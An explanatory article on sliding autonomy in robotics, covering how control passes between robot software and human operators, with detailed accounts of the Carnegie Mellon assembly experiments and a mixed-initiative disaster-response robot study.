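# Sliding autonomy in robotics: how human operators step in when a robot's control policy fails

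## What sliding autonomy is

Sliding autonomy is a way of running a robot in which control passes back and forth between the robot's software and a human operator during a task. The software performs most of the task. When it reaches a situation it handles badly, a person takes over temporarily or makes a single decision, and then the software continues. The idea came from research on undersea vehicles, space missions and search robots, and companies that run driverless taxis now rely on versions of it.

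*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates sliding autonomy with an imagined fleet of delivery robots. Most are travelling along quiet pavements, but one has encountered a crowd and needs a human operator. That robot's state consists of its position, its speed and the people in front of it. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action, such as slowing down or turning left. Engineers can program a policy by hand or train one, often by imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy actions that a human demonstrated. Swamy and colleagues write the robot's policy as π_R and treat the operator as a second policy, π_H, which also maps states to actions. The robot's actions come from π_H while the human is in control and from π_R the rest of the time.

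If the training data came mostly from empty pavements, a dense crowd is an out-of-distribution state, meaning a situation unlike those in the data. A learned policy still produces an action there, but nothing in the policy marks that action as a guess, which is a large part of why these failures are hard to catch. An out-of-distribution state doesn't always lead to failure, since a robot can get through a street festival by luck. A robot can also fail in a familiar situation, for example by misjudging a kerb after training on thousands of them. Policies that engineers wrote by hand fail too, even though they have no training data.

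Suppose the delivery robot stops and sends a help request, a signal that it needs a human to take over or answer a question. An operator several miles away opens its camera feeds and steers it round the crowd. Controlling a robot's movements directly from a distance is called teleoperation, and the period in which the human has control is called a takeover.

Sliding autonomy lies between full autonomy and constant teleoperation. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) at Carnegie Mellon University argue that an open environment holds too many contingencies for engineers to provide for each one. Constant teleoperation needs many operators and suffers from communication delays and a poor view of the scene. The economic case for sliding autonomy depends on robots needing help rarely and briefly. If each robot needs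 six minutes of help an hour, one operator can serve at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because requests overlap. As the policy improves, the same operator can look after more robots.

### The six steps of an intervention

An intervention can look like a single event, a person grabbing the controls. It breaks down into six steps, and robots differ a good deal in who or what carries out each of them:

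1. Notice the trouble.
2. Decide to hand over.
3. Choose an operator.
4. Let the operator understand the scene.
5. Act.
6. Return control.

Either a person watching a video feed or the robot's software can detect trouble. The software check may be simple. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* (Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, 2002) describes a search robot that combined acceleration, wheel speed and the current drawn from its batteries into one measure of unexpected resistance to motion. The robot stopped when the measure passed a limit set by the user. That works for a robot pushing against rubble, but it would not help the delivery robot, whose wheels still turn freely when something is walking around in front of it. A check like this covers only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of, so later researchers looked for more general warning signs.

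A robot that notices trouble must still decide whether to hand over control. The delivery robot could wait for the crowd to thin, or back up and try another path. Asking for help needlessly wastes an operator's time, but failing to ask when help is needed may end in a collision. In 2002, Bruemmer and colleagues identified the question of how and when a robot should ask for help as a major line of enquiry, which they left to their upcoming experiments. Sellner's group had the software predict how long the human and the robot would each take. Whatever rule it follows, the robot also needs something safe to do until somebody answers. When a road vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a safe state, such as being stopped at the kerb, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

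With one robot and one person, choosing an operator is trivial. With many operators, a rule has to route each request to one of them. When robots outnumber operators, a person or a program must instead choose which robot a free operator helps, and Swamy and colleagues study this problem. Delay at this step matters as much as at any other, because a delivery robot waiting for an operator obstructs the pavement.

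The operator then needs situational awareness, an understanding of where the robot is, what it is doing and what has gone wrong. A person who watches a single robot can maintain this as events unfold. Sellner and colleagues point out that a person who covers several robots, or who was busy with another job, has to rebuild it each time, and the researchers want the software to count that time when it decides whether to ask for help. Bruemmer's team saw an operator struggle to maintain this awareness at a robot competition. Their mapping software did not yet work with the rest of the system, and the operator had trouble remembering where the robot was in the arena. The team judged the missing map the greatest hindrance to the whole interaction. The robot had a colour camera and a thermal camera, but pictures of what lies ahead of a robot do not show where it has been.

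When a human steps in, they may teleoperate the whole robot, control one part of it, or supply a single missing fact. For road vehicles, "remote assistance" means that a distant human answers questions or suggests a route while the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking. In "remote driving", the distant human controls steering, braking and acceleration. Some software safeguards can stay on during a takeover. Bruemmer's robot had a "safe mode" in which the user directed its movements and the software still halted it just before a collision.

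Returning control is easy to overlook, but doing it badly can undo the operator's work. If the operator hands back control while the delivery robot is still in the crowd, the policy is back in the situation it could not handle. The software may also need information about what the operator did, for instance that the parcel is already on the doorstep. Returning control is more complicated in a team, because the other robots have kept working in the meantime. To address this, Sellner and colleagues had the robots monitor one another, so that the team stayed coordinated while a human controlled one of them.

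### Who may start a handover

Sellner and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that recur throughout the field. In system-initiative sliding autonomy, only the robot's software can start a handover, and the operator steps in when asked. In mixed-initiative sliding autonomy, the operator can also step in at any time without being asked. The researchers intended system-initiative for settings where the operator has little time to spare from other robots or other work, and mixed-initiative for settings where a person can spend more time watching.

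A system-initiative design depends on the software's ability to detect its own trouble. If the delivery robot classifies an open trench as pavement, it sends no request, and an operator who happens to see the trench on a screen has no way to intervene. Mixed-initiative control lets the operator take over without a request, but this helps only if someone is watching. If a company gives each operator so many robots that nobody watches any of them, the system works as system-initiative in practice, even if the operators have a takeover button.

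The operator can also hold all the initiative. Sellner and colleagues mention an earlier map-building system by Nielsen and others in which the operator set the level of autonomy throughout and the robots never explicitly requested assistance. Bruemmer and colleagues use "mixed-initiative" more loosely than the Carnegie Mellon group. Their robot could refuse a command that its software classed as dangerous, and they counted that as initiative too.

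### Where the idea came from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators at a distance, with more or less help from a computer. Their work gave later engineers a scale of levels of automation. Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and colleagues, in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Remote Robotic Sensor Deployment*, set out a version with eight steps:

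1. The human does the whole task, and the machine only carries out the physical operation.
2. The human asks the computer for options and picks one.
3. The computer offers the human options.
4. The computer offers options and recommends one of them.
5. The computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and performs it unless the human objects.
7. The computer acts and then informs the human.
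8. The computer does everything on its own.

Levels 5 and 6 differ mainly in what the robot does when the human doesn't respond. If the radio link drops, a robot at level 5 stands still and waits for approval, while a robot at level 6 goes ahead. Anyone who designs a help request has to choose between those two behaviours.

Sliding autonomy lets a system move between positions on a scale of this kind during a task. Much of the early work on this came from NASA and its contractors. Debra Schreckenghost, of the contractor TRACLabs, explained in 1999 that the work was needed because operations staff were shrinking, automation was becoming more capable, and people still had to be able to work with the automated systems. The problem would be harder on Mars. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, a paper from the late 1990s, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues note that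 a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, too long for controllers on Earth to teleoperate a rover on lengthy missions. Astronauts on the planet could do it, but their time would be scarce. One schedule reproduced in the paper allots each crew member one hour a day for monitoring, inspecting and repairing all the base's systems. In a 90-day ground test, four people each spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had only a small subset of those systems and engineers were on call around the clock.

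Dorais and colleagues concluded that a fully autonomous rover would use a large share of its development time and computing power on situations it will probably never meet, and that it is simpler to design one that can call on a human. This is still the main argument for sliding autonomy. They wanted systems to have "adjustable autonomy", meaning that a system can switch between many levels of autonomy while it operates, and that a human user, another system or the system itself can make the change.

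They also split "level of autonomy" into several quantities, whereas the eight-step scale has only one. A rover is more autonomous if it accepts more complex commands ("find evidence of stratification in a rock" rather than "go straight 10 meters"), controls more of its own subsystems, may override a person in more circumstances, or can run longer on its own. These quantities can change independently. For example, an astronaut might take over a rover's camera and leave the driving to the software, which lowers autonomy for the camera without changing the rest of the mission.

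Members of the same group built a working example, which Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*. The software controls a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, and the user can intervene at any level of the task. According to Sellner and colleagues, the operator could correct the arm when its camera guidance went wrong, take part in the planning, or teleoperate the arm through tasks it couldn't do on its own.

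In the late 1990s, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur developed what they called collaborative control. Their robot could ask the operator for help in working out where it was or what a sensor reading meant, and the operator could also ask the robot questions. Sellner and colleagues found this limited because the robot always performed the task itself and the human only supplied missing information. They wanted the operator to be able to take over all or part of the task. Remote assistance for road vehicles resembles collaborative control.

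Bruemmer's search robot, which the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory demonstrated in Edmonton in 2002, combined several of these ideas in four modes. In teleoperation the user did everything, and the robot acted on its own only to stop if communications failed. Safe mode added collision protection. In what the team called shared control, the robot chose its own path through the few metres around it and the user gave occasional directions, often at the robot's request. In full autonomy the user only set a task, such as searching an area. The team reports that its most successful competition runs were mainly in shared control, but it gives no measurements comparing the modes, so this is weak evidence that an intermediate level of autonomy is best. In the companion paper on sensor deployment, Bruemmer and colleagues also point to mode confusion, a hazard of any adjustable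 level of autonomy. An operator who believes the robot is in safe mode when it is in teleoperation will wrongly expect it to stop at a wall.

Sellner and colleagues did not coin the term "sliding autonomy", which appears in the Edmonton paper four years before the Carnegie Mellon article of 2006. In a footnote, they accept that Dorais and colleagues mean the same thing by "adjustable", but they prefer "sliding" because they feel "adjustable" suggests a level fixed before the task starts, whereas "sliding" suggests movement back and forth while it runs. The objection is fair as to connotation but has little force as to substance, because the NASA definition includes the words "while the system operates".

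Most of this work considered one person and one robot. In *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams*, Dias, Kannan and colleagues (2008) studied teams with several of each, which they tested on a treasure hunt. They list six capabilities such a team needs: requesting help, maintaining coordination, establishing situational awareness, interacting at different levels of granularity, prioritizing team members, and learning from interactions. Many of these correspond to steps of an intervention. For instance, prioritizing team members relates to the choice of operator, and granularity relates to how much of the task the human takes over. Learning is not one of the six steps of an intervention because it happens after the robot regains control, when engineers use what the human did to improve the policy. The list has no separate entry for returning control.

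### The difference from shared autonomy

In shared autonomy, the human and the robot control the same movement at once, usually with the robot inferring what the human intends. If the delivery robot worked this way, the operator would push a joystick towards a gap in the crowd, the software would estimate which gap the operator meant, and the wheels would follow a mixture of the operator's and the software's commands. Under sliding autonomy, either the operator or the policy commands a given movement at a given moment, and the designer must decide when to switch. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues make the same distinction in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, using the older terms "shared control" for combined actions and "traded control" for alternating periods of control. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, a Carnegie Mellon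 paper on robot assembly, introduces sliding autonomy as "a mode of shared control".

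## Three robots that ask for help when a human would be faster

Sellner and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon group that separated system-initiative from mixed-initiative control, also compared the two in an experiment. Three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors, called nodes. The group hoped that robot teams would eventually assemble kilometre-wide solar power arrays in orbit, with a few operators on Earth overseeing many teams. To roughly imitate weightlessness, they put the nodes on casters. A loose node rolls away when a robot pushes a beam into it, so another robot has to hold it still.

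The first robot, a crane, held the node in place by lowering a hollow square over its top. The second, the Mobile Manipulator, was an arm on a wheeled base that carried each beam with an electromagnet and pushed the ends into the nodes. The third, the Roving Eye, was a wheeled robot with a pair of cameras, and the other two relied on it to locate everything. To simplify the vision problem, the researchers stuck bar codes on every important object. For each side of the square they were building, the crane braced a node while the arm inserted one end of the beam. Then the crane and the Roving Eye moved to the other end, and the robots repeated the operation. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later review of the project by Simmons, Singh and colleagues, gives the tolerances as half a centimetre and five degrees.

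Without human help, the robots took 7.3 minutes on average to complete a side and succeeded on 75% of sides. If the sides fail independently, the robots have about a 32% chance of finishing the whole square.

### Handing over half a task

Nearly every task in the robots' software had an action part, which moved the robot, and a monitoring part, which looked for failures and determined when the task was complete. A human could take over either part while the software handled the other.

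Docking a beam shows why this is useful. The arm moved well, but the final clearance between beam and node was about as small as the error in the camera robot's measurements, so the software sometimes couldn't tell whether the beam had gone in. A person watching the video could use other clues and was often better at judging whether the beam was in place or stuck. It therefore made sense for the software to do the docking and the human to monitor it.

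When the camera robot lost sight of a bar code, the opposite division of work made sense. The human aimed the camera, while the software kept monitoring for the bar code and controlling the robot's wheels. The software could only sweep the camera over a grid, whereas a person who understood the workspace could point it where the object was likely to be. But a person can't easily tell when the software has recognised a bar code, because its image processing works so differently from human sight. Once the task ended, the software returned each component to its previous mode.

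This divides control more finely than switching a whole robot between modes, as Bruemmer's search robot did. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the operator still could not give advice, such as asking the arm to use a different node or the team to build the left side first, without taking control. They planned to add such commands, partly so that each intervention would take less of the operator's time.

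### Comparing expected times

When a task began, and again after every failure, the software decided who should attempt it by predicting how long the robot and the human operator would each take. The researchers chose this over a fixed rule, such as trying twice and then asking for help, because they thought no such rule would cover all the exceptional cases. A robot could therefore ask for help before anything had gone wrong. If the records showed that a particular operator was usually quicker at a task, the software gave it to that operator at the outset.

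The predictions came from records of earlier attempts, sorted by how many times the same party had already failed at the task. This sorting was useful because assembly times fall into clusters, and earlier failures predicted further failures. A smooth docking might take one minute and a docking with a failed first attempt three, so an average over both would be a poor estimate for either.

In simplified notation, the rule is:

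T(i, j) = min{ R(i, j), H(i, j) }

R(i, j) = p_i × a_i + (1 − p_i) × [ b_i + T(i + 1, j) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the number of times the robot has already failed at this task, and j is the number of times the human has.
- T(i, j) is the expected time to finish the task if every attempt from now on goes to whichever party has the shorter expected time.
- R(i, j) is the expected time to finish if the robot makes the next attempt, and H(i, j) is the same quantity if the human makes it.
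- p_i is the probability that the robot's next attempt succeeds after i failures.
- a_i is the average length of such an attempt when it succeeds, and b_i is its average length when it fails.

The first line is the choice of who makes the next attempt. The second line averages over the two possible outcomes of a robot's attempt. If the robot succeeds, the task ends after time a_i. If it fails, the team has used time b_i and faces the same choice again with one more robot failure counted. A matching equation gives H(i, j) from the human's success rates and times.

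A failure could be physical, such as a beam wedged at an angle against a node or a camera search that didn't find its bar code. An attempt also counted as a failure if it took longer than the average time plus an adjustable multiple of the spread in past times. This time limit applied to people as well. Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the time limit was the main trigger for the software to request a task back.

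The recursion has to stop because the records contain a limited number of consecutive failures. Let n be the largest number of earlier failures on record. Sellner and colleagues set p_(n+1) = 1 and a_(n+1) = a_n, so the first attempt beyond the data always succeeds and takes as long as a success on the attempt before it. They call this assumption optimistic but expect it to have little effect when the records are reasonably large, since the chance of reaching the end of them is low.

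### A worked example

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the robot's first try at docking a beam succeeds 80% of the time and its second try 40% of the time. A successful try takes 60 s and a failed one takes 120 s. The human always succeeds and takes 150 s. The records contain no third tries by the robot.

The robot has just failed once. If it tries again, it has a 40% chance of finishing in 60 s and a 60% chance of wasting 120 s and still having the task to do. Under the paper's assumption, a third try would then succeed in 60 s:

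R(1, 0) = 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + 60) = 132 s

That beats the human's 150 s, so the robot tries again without asking. Now suppose instead that a robot which has failed twice needs the human to finish the job:

R(1, 0) = 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + 150) = 186 s

In this calculation the human is faster, so the robot should ask for help immediately. The two calculations differ only in their assumptions about a third try, which nobody has observed.

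The researchers' defence of the assumption holds at the start of the task, when the chance of two failures in a row is only 12%. The robot's expected time is then about 98 s on the optimistic view and 102 s on the other, so the robot should go first either way. But the software has to decide whether to ask for help after one failure. By then, the chance of a second failure, where the records end, is 60%. The second try is worth making only if a third would succeed about 86% of the time, with the human finishing the job if it failed. That seems unlikely for a robot whose success rate has just dropped from 80% to 40%.

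The optimism is useful in one way, because it leads the robot to make a third try and record the result, so the next prediction can use that data. If the software designer assumed the worst wherever data was missing, the robot would always ask for help at that point, and the designer would never find out whether a third try works. But the extra tries hurt performance on the current task, and data on long runs of failure builds up slowly because such runs are rare.

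Sellner and colleagues admit that the records can make the party that takes over look faster than it is. Giving up control counts as a failure for the party that had it, and the other party's time is measured only from the handover. If the arm works a beam almost into place before its time runs out, and the operator finishes with a ten-second nudge, the records show a ten-second docking by the operator. The software then becomes too likely to call on that operator next time. The proposed remedy was to sort each party's times by the other party's failures too.

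The software also did not account for the operator's existing workload. It could send one person several requests at once and leave the robots waiting while that person dealt with them in turn. In the example, an operator with 100 s of other work to finish first would need 250 s in all, so the robot's second try, at 186 s, would be the better choice even on the pessimistic assumption. The researchers proposed adding the expected length of the operator's queue to the human's time, which would improve the decision about whether to ask. Swamy and colleagues took up the separate problem of deciding which of several waiting robots to serve first.

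The rule does not depend on why an attempt failed. Later researchers replaced the count of failures with learned estimates of risk based on what the robot senses. The rule also treats a minute of operator time and a minute of robot time as equally valuable. Sellner and colleagues considered a fuller version that would account for labour costs, hardware and repairs, but left it for future work.

### Operators who are still learning

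The average of a beginner's past times on a task is a poor forecast of their next time, because beginners are still getting faster. *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Sellner, Simmons and Singh, 2005) reports experiments with users in which a logarithmic curve predicted a person's next time more accurately than a straight line, an exponential or a quadratic.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of practice saves the same amount of time. If a beginner takes 400 s on the first attempt and saves 50 s with each doubling, the second attempt takes 350 s, the fourth 300 s, the eighth 250 s and the sixteenth 200 s. The seventeenth is only about 4 s quicker than the sixteenth. The software refitted the curve for each person and task as new times came in, and used the curve's next point as the person's expected time. While a person was learning, it made no separate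 forecasts for successes and failures, because the researchers hadn't found a way to predict them independently.

A person's performance on a task generally levelled off after 15 to 20 attempts. The software then treated the person as an expert and went back to using averages, but only of the times recorded after that point.

The researchers had meant to run their main experiment with people from outside the project, but after 14 hours of training these novices were still three times slower than experts at the whole job. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) gives some reason to think that slow learning is common. It cites earlier work in which operators were still improving when an hour of practice ended, even though that work used simple tasks or pure teleoperation.

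The rule's recommendation can change when the operator is slow. If the human in the example is a novice who needs 450 s instead of 150 s, a second try by the robot after one failure has an expected time of 366 s, even if the novice has to finish whenever that try fails. The robot should therefore keep trying. This keeps slow operators from delaying the team, but it also gives them little practice. The software uses only the next point on the learning curve, so it doesn't count the time that a trained operator would save later.

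### Four ways of running the team

The novices were too slow for a useful comparison, so Sellner and colleagues used two project members as operators. Each run involved assembling one side of the square, and the two operators' runs came in random order. There were 120 runs in total, including 24 in which the robots worked on their own.

| Mode | Who can start a handover | What the operator does | Runs |
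|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nobody | There is no operator | 24 |
| System-initiative | The software | Works on another task with the screens off until a sound calls for help | 32 |
| Mixed-initiative | The software or the operator | Watches throughout and may step in | 40 |
| Teleoperation | Nobody | Controls all three robots | 24 |

During teleoperation, the operator sat facing away from the robots. She saw the picture from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the parts' positions, and she moved the robots with a knob she could push, pull and twist in any direction. The software used each operator's recorded speed from these runs as the starting point for its predictions in the two sliding modes.

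Teleoperation averaged between 729 and 911 seconds per side, depending on the operator, while every mode with some autonomy averaged between 437 and 492 seconds. But teleoperation succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the robots alone, and the sliding modes generally fell in between. The researchers conclude that sliding autonomy combines most of the robots' speed with much of the human's reliability. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, a companion paper on the same kind of assembly, reports the same pattern.

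The speed result is better supported than the reliability result. The times exclude failed runs, which makes full autonomy look faster because it failed most often. But if each failed side had taken as long as a successful one and the robots had then started again, full autonomy would still average about 580 s per completed side, well below teleoperation. The reliability result depends on very few events, since with 24 runs per mode, 75% is 18 successes and 96% is 23. If the two modes were equally reliable, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten.

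With the first operator, system-initiative control was no more reliable than the robots alone. The screens were off, so she could help only with failures that the software detected. Sellner and colleagues conclude that system-initiative control gains little when the software detects few failures, and they recommend mixed-initiative control whenever the software would miss most of them.

The same operator's sides took slightly longer on average under mixed-initiative control than under system-initiative control, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that an overeager operator may have taken over tasks that the robots would have done faster. Operators in the mixed-initiative mode had instructions to step in whenever they thought they could do better than the system, and people can misjudge that.

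After each run the operators filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire with items on mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Teleoperation scored roughly twice as high as the sliding modes. The two operators disagreed about how the sliding modes compared. The first found system-initiative control light work, and the second found it frustrating. Sellner and colleagues attributed this to the rule for requesting help, which sends the most requests to the fastest people. The robots may call a fast operator back almost as soon as she returns to her other work, while a slow one may wait through a 15-minute run with hardly any requests. Simmons and colleagues later wrote that operators reported much lower workloads when they didn't have to watch constantly, but the 2006 article had only two operators, too few to support such a confident claim.

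The experiment also doesn't show how much of the extra reliability came from the operator's right to interrupt and how much from her continuous view of the robots, because mixed-initiative control gave her both and system-initiative control gave her neither. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, a later study of a remotely driven robot, found a related trade-off. The work went faster and felt easier when the robot started the switches in control, but operators understood the situation better when they started the switches themselves.

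### Replaying the last few seconds

An operator arriving from other work may see in a live picture that a beam is resting against a node, but not whether the beam slipped or never lined up. Sellner and colleagues had the software keep a recording of the last few seconds and play it to the operator with the request for help. Their second experiment tested how much recording to show and from which cameras.

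The 32 participants watched recordings of docking attempts in which a robot had asked for help, and chose from a list of seven errors the one that had occurred. Beforehand they read an overview of the task and saw one example of each error. Between trials they played a video game, to imitate an operator busy with other work. The recordings lasted 0, 5, 10 or 20 s, where 0 meant a still picture. There were four displays:

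- the Roving Eye's video alone
- that video with the computer drawing of the beam and node
- that video with two further videos, one from above the crane and one from outside the workspace
- all of these together

This made 16 combinations. Each participant saw four of them, six times each, which comes to 768 trials in all.

People answered fastest after 5 to 10 s of recording, with the Roving Eye's video alone or alongside the drawing. Adding the other two videos slowed them down, but adding the drawing didn't slow them significantly. The researchers think combining raw videos from several angles takes more mental effort than using the drawing, though they say they have no direct proof.

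Response times included the length of the clip, because the clock started when the recording began and nobody could answer until it had finished. People who saw a 5 s or 10 s clip were still quicker overall than people who saw a still picture, which makes that result stronger. The slower answers after 20 s clips are less informative, since a person who recognised the error in the first three seconds still had to wait for the remaining 17.

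Participants identified the error most accurately when given 20 s of recording, and the extra videos also improved accuracy. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), an earlier report on the replay experiment, names 10 s of three videos as the most accurate choice. The journal article found no significant difference in accuracy between 10 and 20 s, so the two accounts are easy to reconcile.

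The best setting depends on how much recovery time a wrong diagnosis wastes, which the experiment didn't measure because it ended before anyone tried to fix anything. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 120 s, raising accuracy by ten percentage points saves 12 s on average and justifies up to 12 s more of watching. The researchers make the same point without the numbers, and warn that misclassifications may slow the team more than one would infer from their results. They also suspect that experts would need less recording than these beginners did. One purpose of the experiment was to measure how long operators take to get oriented, so that the expected-time rule could include it.

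### Trouble handing a task back

The expected-time rule left operators with no effective way to decline a task. When an operator returned one, the software repeated its calculation and nearly always assigned the task to her again. Each refusal counted as a failure on her record, but changing the outcome took many refusals unless the two predictions were very close. Sellner and colleagues considered letting the operator force the robot to make the next attempt, or declare that she was unwilling to do the task at all. The second option would give the software information missing from its timing records, such as that the operator is tired or can see that the job is hopeless.

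Control passed back to the robots smoothly as long as the human had done what the software expected. When an operator used the crane to brace a node, for example, the Roving Eye kept its cameras on the crane. Once they showed the node in place, the arm approached with the beam, the Roving Eye turned to the beam's tip and the crane stayed still. The operator could move the crane along any path because the software checked only the final result.

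The team lost its coordination if the operator did more than her assigned task. If she braced a node and then undid an earlier connection, or went on to a later step because it looked convenient, the frame no longer matched the software's fixed sequence of tasks. The software could retry a step, but it had no planner to find another way to finish the square. Simmons and colleagues note that the operator may also give up halfway, or complete the task in a way that violates a condition the next step relies on. They write that it is "by no means a safe assumption" that the human will finish the assigned task and then immediately return control. To resume reliably, they say, the software would have to follow the operator's actions and work out what she was trying to do.

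## A disaster-response robot whose control either side can switch

The assembly software chose between human and robot when a task began and again after each failure, but a robot driving through a damaged building can get into trouble at any point. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes software that continuously checks a robot's progress and can switch control between the operator and the robot while it moves. The operator can drive with a joypad, or click on a map and let the robot navigate to that point. The operator can switch between these modes with a button, and the software can make the same switch without the operator's approval.

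The argument for letting software take control from a person is based on the conditions disaster crews work in. At Fukushima in 2011, power-plant workers in hazmat suits, with little training, drove robots for hours while radiation alarms went off. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but the crews didn't trust these and relied on pure teleoperation. Operators also have other duties, such as telling rescuers where the victims are, and a robot controlled by joypad makes no progress while its operator is busy with them.

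### Comparing the robot with an ideal driver

The software measures the robot's progress against a second navigation program, called the "expert". The expert plans a route on a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, and continually outputs the speed at which the robot should be moving towards its destination. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed from this speed to get an error. The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but its acceleration limits keep the speed the expert outputs within 0.1 m/s of the robot's current speed. A robot that is standing still when it should be moving therefore has the largest possible error, 0.1 m/s.

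Robots slow down briefly for all sorts of harmless reasons, so the software smooths the error over time:

E_t = α × e_t + (1 − α) × E_(t−1)

- e_t is the latest error.
- E_t is the smoothed error.
- α is the weight on the latest error, which the researchers set to 0.06.

The software's threshold for switching control is a smoothed error of about 0.07 m/s. If a robot has been keeping pace with the expert and suddenly stops, the smoothed error is 0.006 m/s after one update and passes 0.07 m/s on the twentieth. A robot that lags by a steady 0.06 m/s never reaches the threshold.

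The team based both settings on human behaviour. In an earlier experiment only the operators could switch modes, which the researchers call human-initiative control. The team replayed the robot's recorded motion with many combinations of α and threshold, penalising any proposed switch more than 5 s from a real one, and kept the pair whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own. The software's criterion for "too slow" is therefore based on when operators switched, although the team had also found that operators sometimes switched simply because they preferred one mode.

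The finished version sorts the error into overlapping categories and applies three rules:

1. If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.

These rules apply regardless of who is driving. If the operator has left the robot idle, rule 2 starts the autonomous navigation. If the navigation program is stuck, the same rule hands control to the operator, with an alarm, a spoken announcement of the new mode and a notice on the screen. The software does not determine why progress has stopped. Chiou and colleagues instead assume that whoever receives control is willing to take it and able to do better.

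### The simulated arena

The first experiment used a simulated robot in an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres. Participants had to get it from one end to the other and back, and the researchers hindered the robot and the participant in turn. In one zone, they added random noise to the laser scanner, which made it harder for the robot to locate itself and avoid obstacles. In another, the experimenter gave the participant ten cards, each with pictures of two three-dimensional objects, and the participant had to say whether the objects were identical. The researchers told participants to prioritise the cards and to drive only if they could do both. The two impairments never overlapped, so when one affected the robot or the participant, the other could take over the driving.

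Sixteen people completed a run under mixed-initiative control and another under system-initiative control. The researchers compared these with human-initiative runs that the same people had done seven months earlier.

| Average per run | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | System-initiative | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s | All three from one another |
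| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 | None |
| Time per set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s | Human-initiative slower than the other two |
| Errors on the cards | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | None |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 | Human-initiative higher than the other two; the other two borderline |
| Switches of control | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | System-initiative fewer than the other two |

Runs under mixed-initiative control were 44 s shorter than under human-initiative control, and the workload was lighter, but everyone had done the human-initiative run first. Chiou and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed, though they note that seven months is a long gap. They also argue that practice at switching can't explain the system-initiative result, since operators couldn't switch control in that mode. That is true, but operators could still have benefited from earlier practice at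 driving, at the cards and at finding their way round the same arena.

The comparison between mixed-initiative and system-initiative control avoids this problem because the researchers varied the order of those two runs. Mixed-initiative control was 18 s faster, and it added a button that let the operator switch. This comparison is therefore evidence for letting the human switch. The evidence for letting the software switch is weaker because it depends on the comparison with the old data. Under mixed-initiative control, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches.

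Those few switches may still have mattered if knowing that the software would step in let people concentrate on the cards. Participants worked through the cards about as fast as they did with no robot to drive. One said, "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

### The university corridor

The second experiment used a real robot in part of a computer science building at the University of Birmingham. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, steered it from a separate room through three search areas and back to the start. Each area contained a hazard sign and a stuffed animal representing a victim, with a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After leaving each area, the participant had to mark the victim, the hazard and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed the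 entrance to one office. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser's readings in parts of the building, and a weak wireless signal in one office delayed both the commands and the video.

Every participant drove once in each of three modes, this time in varied order.

| Average per run | Teleoperation | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | Teleoperation slower than human-initiative |
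| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | None |
| Time to mark the floor plan | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s | None |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 | None |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 | Teleoperation higher than human-initiative; borderline against mixed-initiative |
| Switches of control | None | 9.1 | 15.1 | Mixed-initiative more than human-initiative |

Human-initiative control clearly beat teleoperation, which supports the idea of letting an operator hand the driving to the robot and take it back. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two in driving time and did not differ significantly from either. The study had twelve participants, so mixed-initiative control could be modestly better or worse than human-initiative control.

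The 44 s advantage from the simulation had disappeared, and mixed-initiative runs were now on average 22 s slower than human-initiative ones. If much of the earlier gain came from practice, it should shrink once the order varied. Chiou and colleagues attributed the change mostly to another cause, which they had observed directly.

### Conflict for control

Some participants drove up to a hazard sign to read the letters. The expert's destination was the centre of the room, so driving towards the sign counted as lost progress, and the error built up until the software switched to autonomous navigation and the robot set off for the centre. The operator pressed the button to take back control, the error built up again, and the software switched again. The researchers call this "conflict for control". It also arose when operators edged the robot past the box, which wasn't on the expert's map.

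The software could not switch control again for a couple of seconds after each change. This didn't prevent the conflicts, apparently because they lasted longer than that. A longer lockout would have slowed the cycle, but it would also have left a stuck robot waiting.

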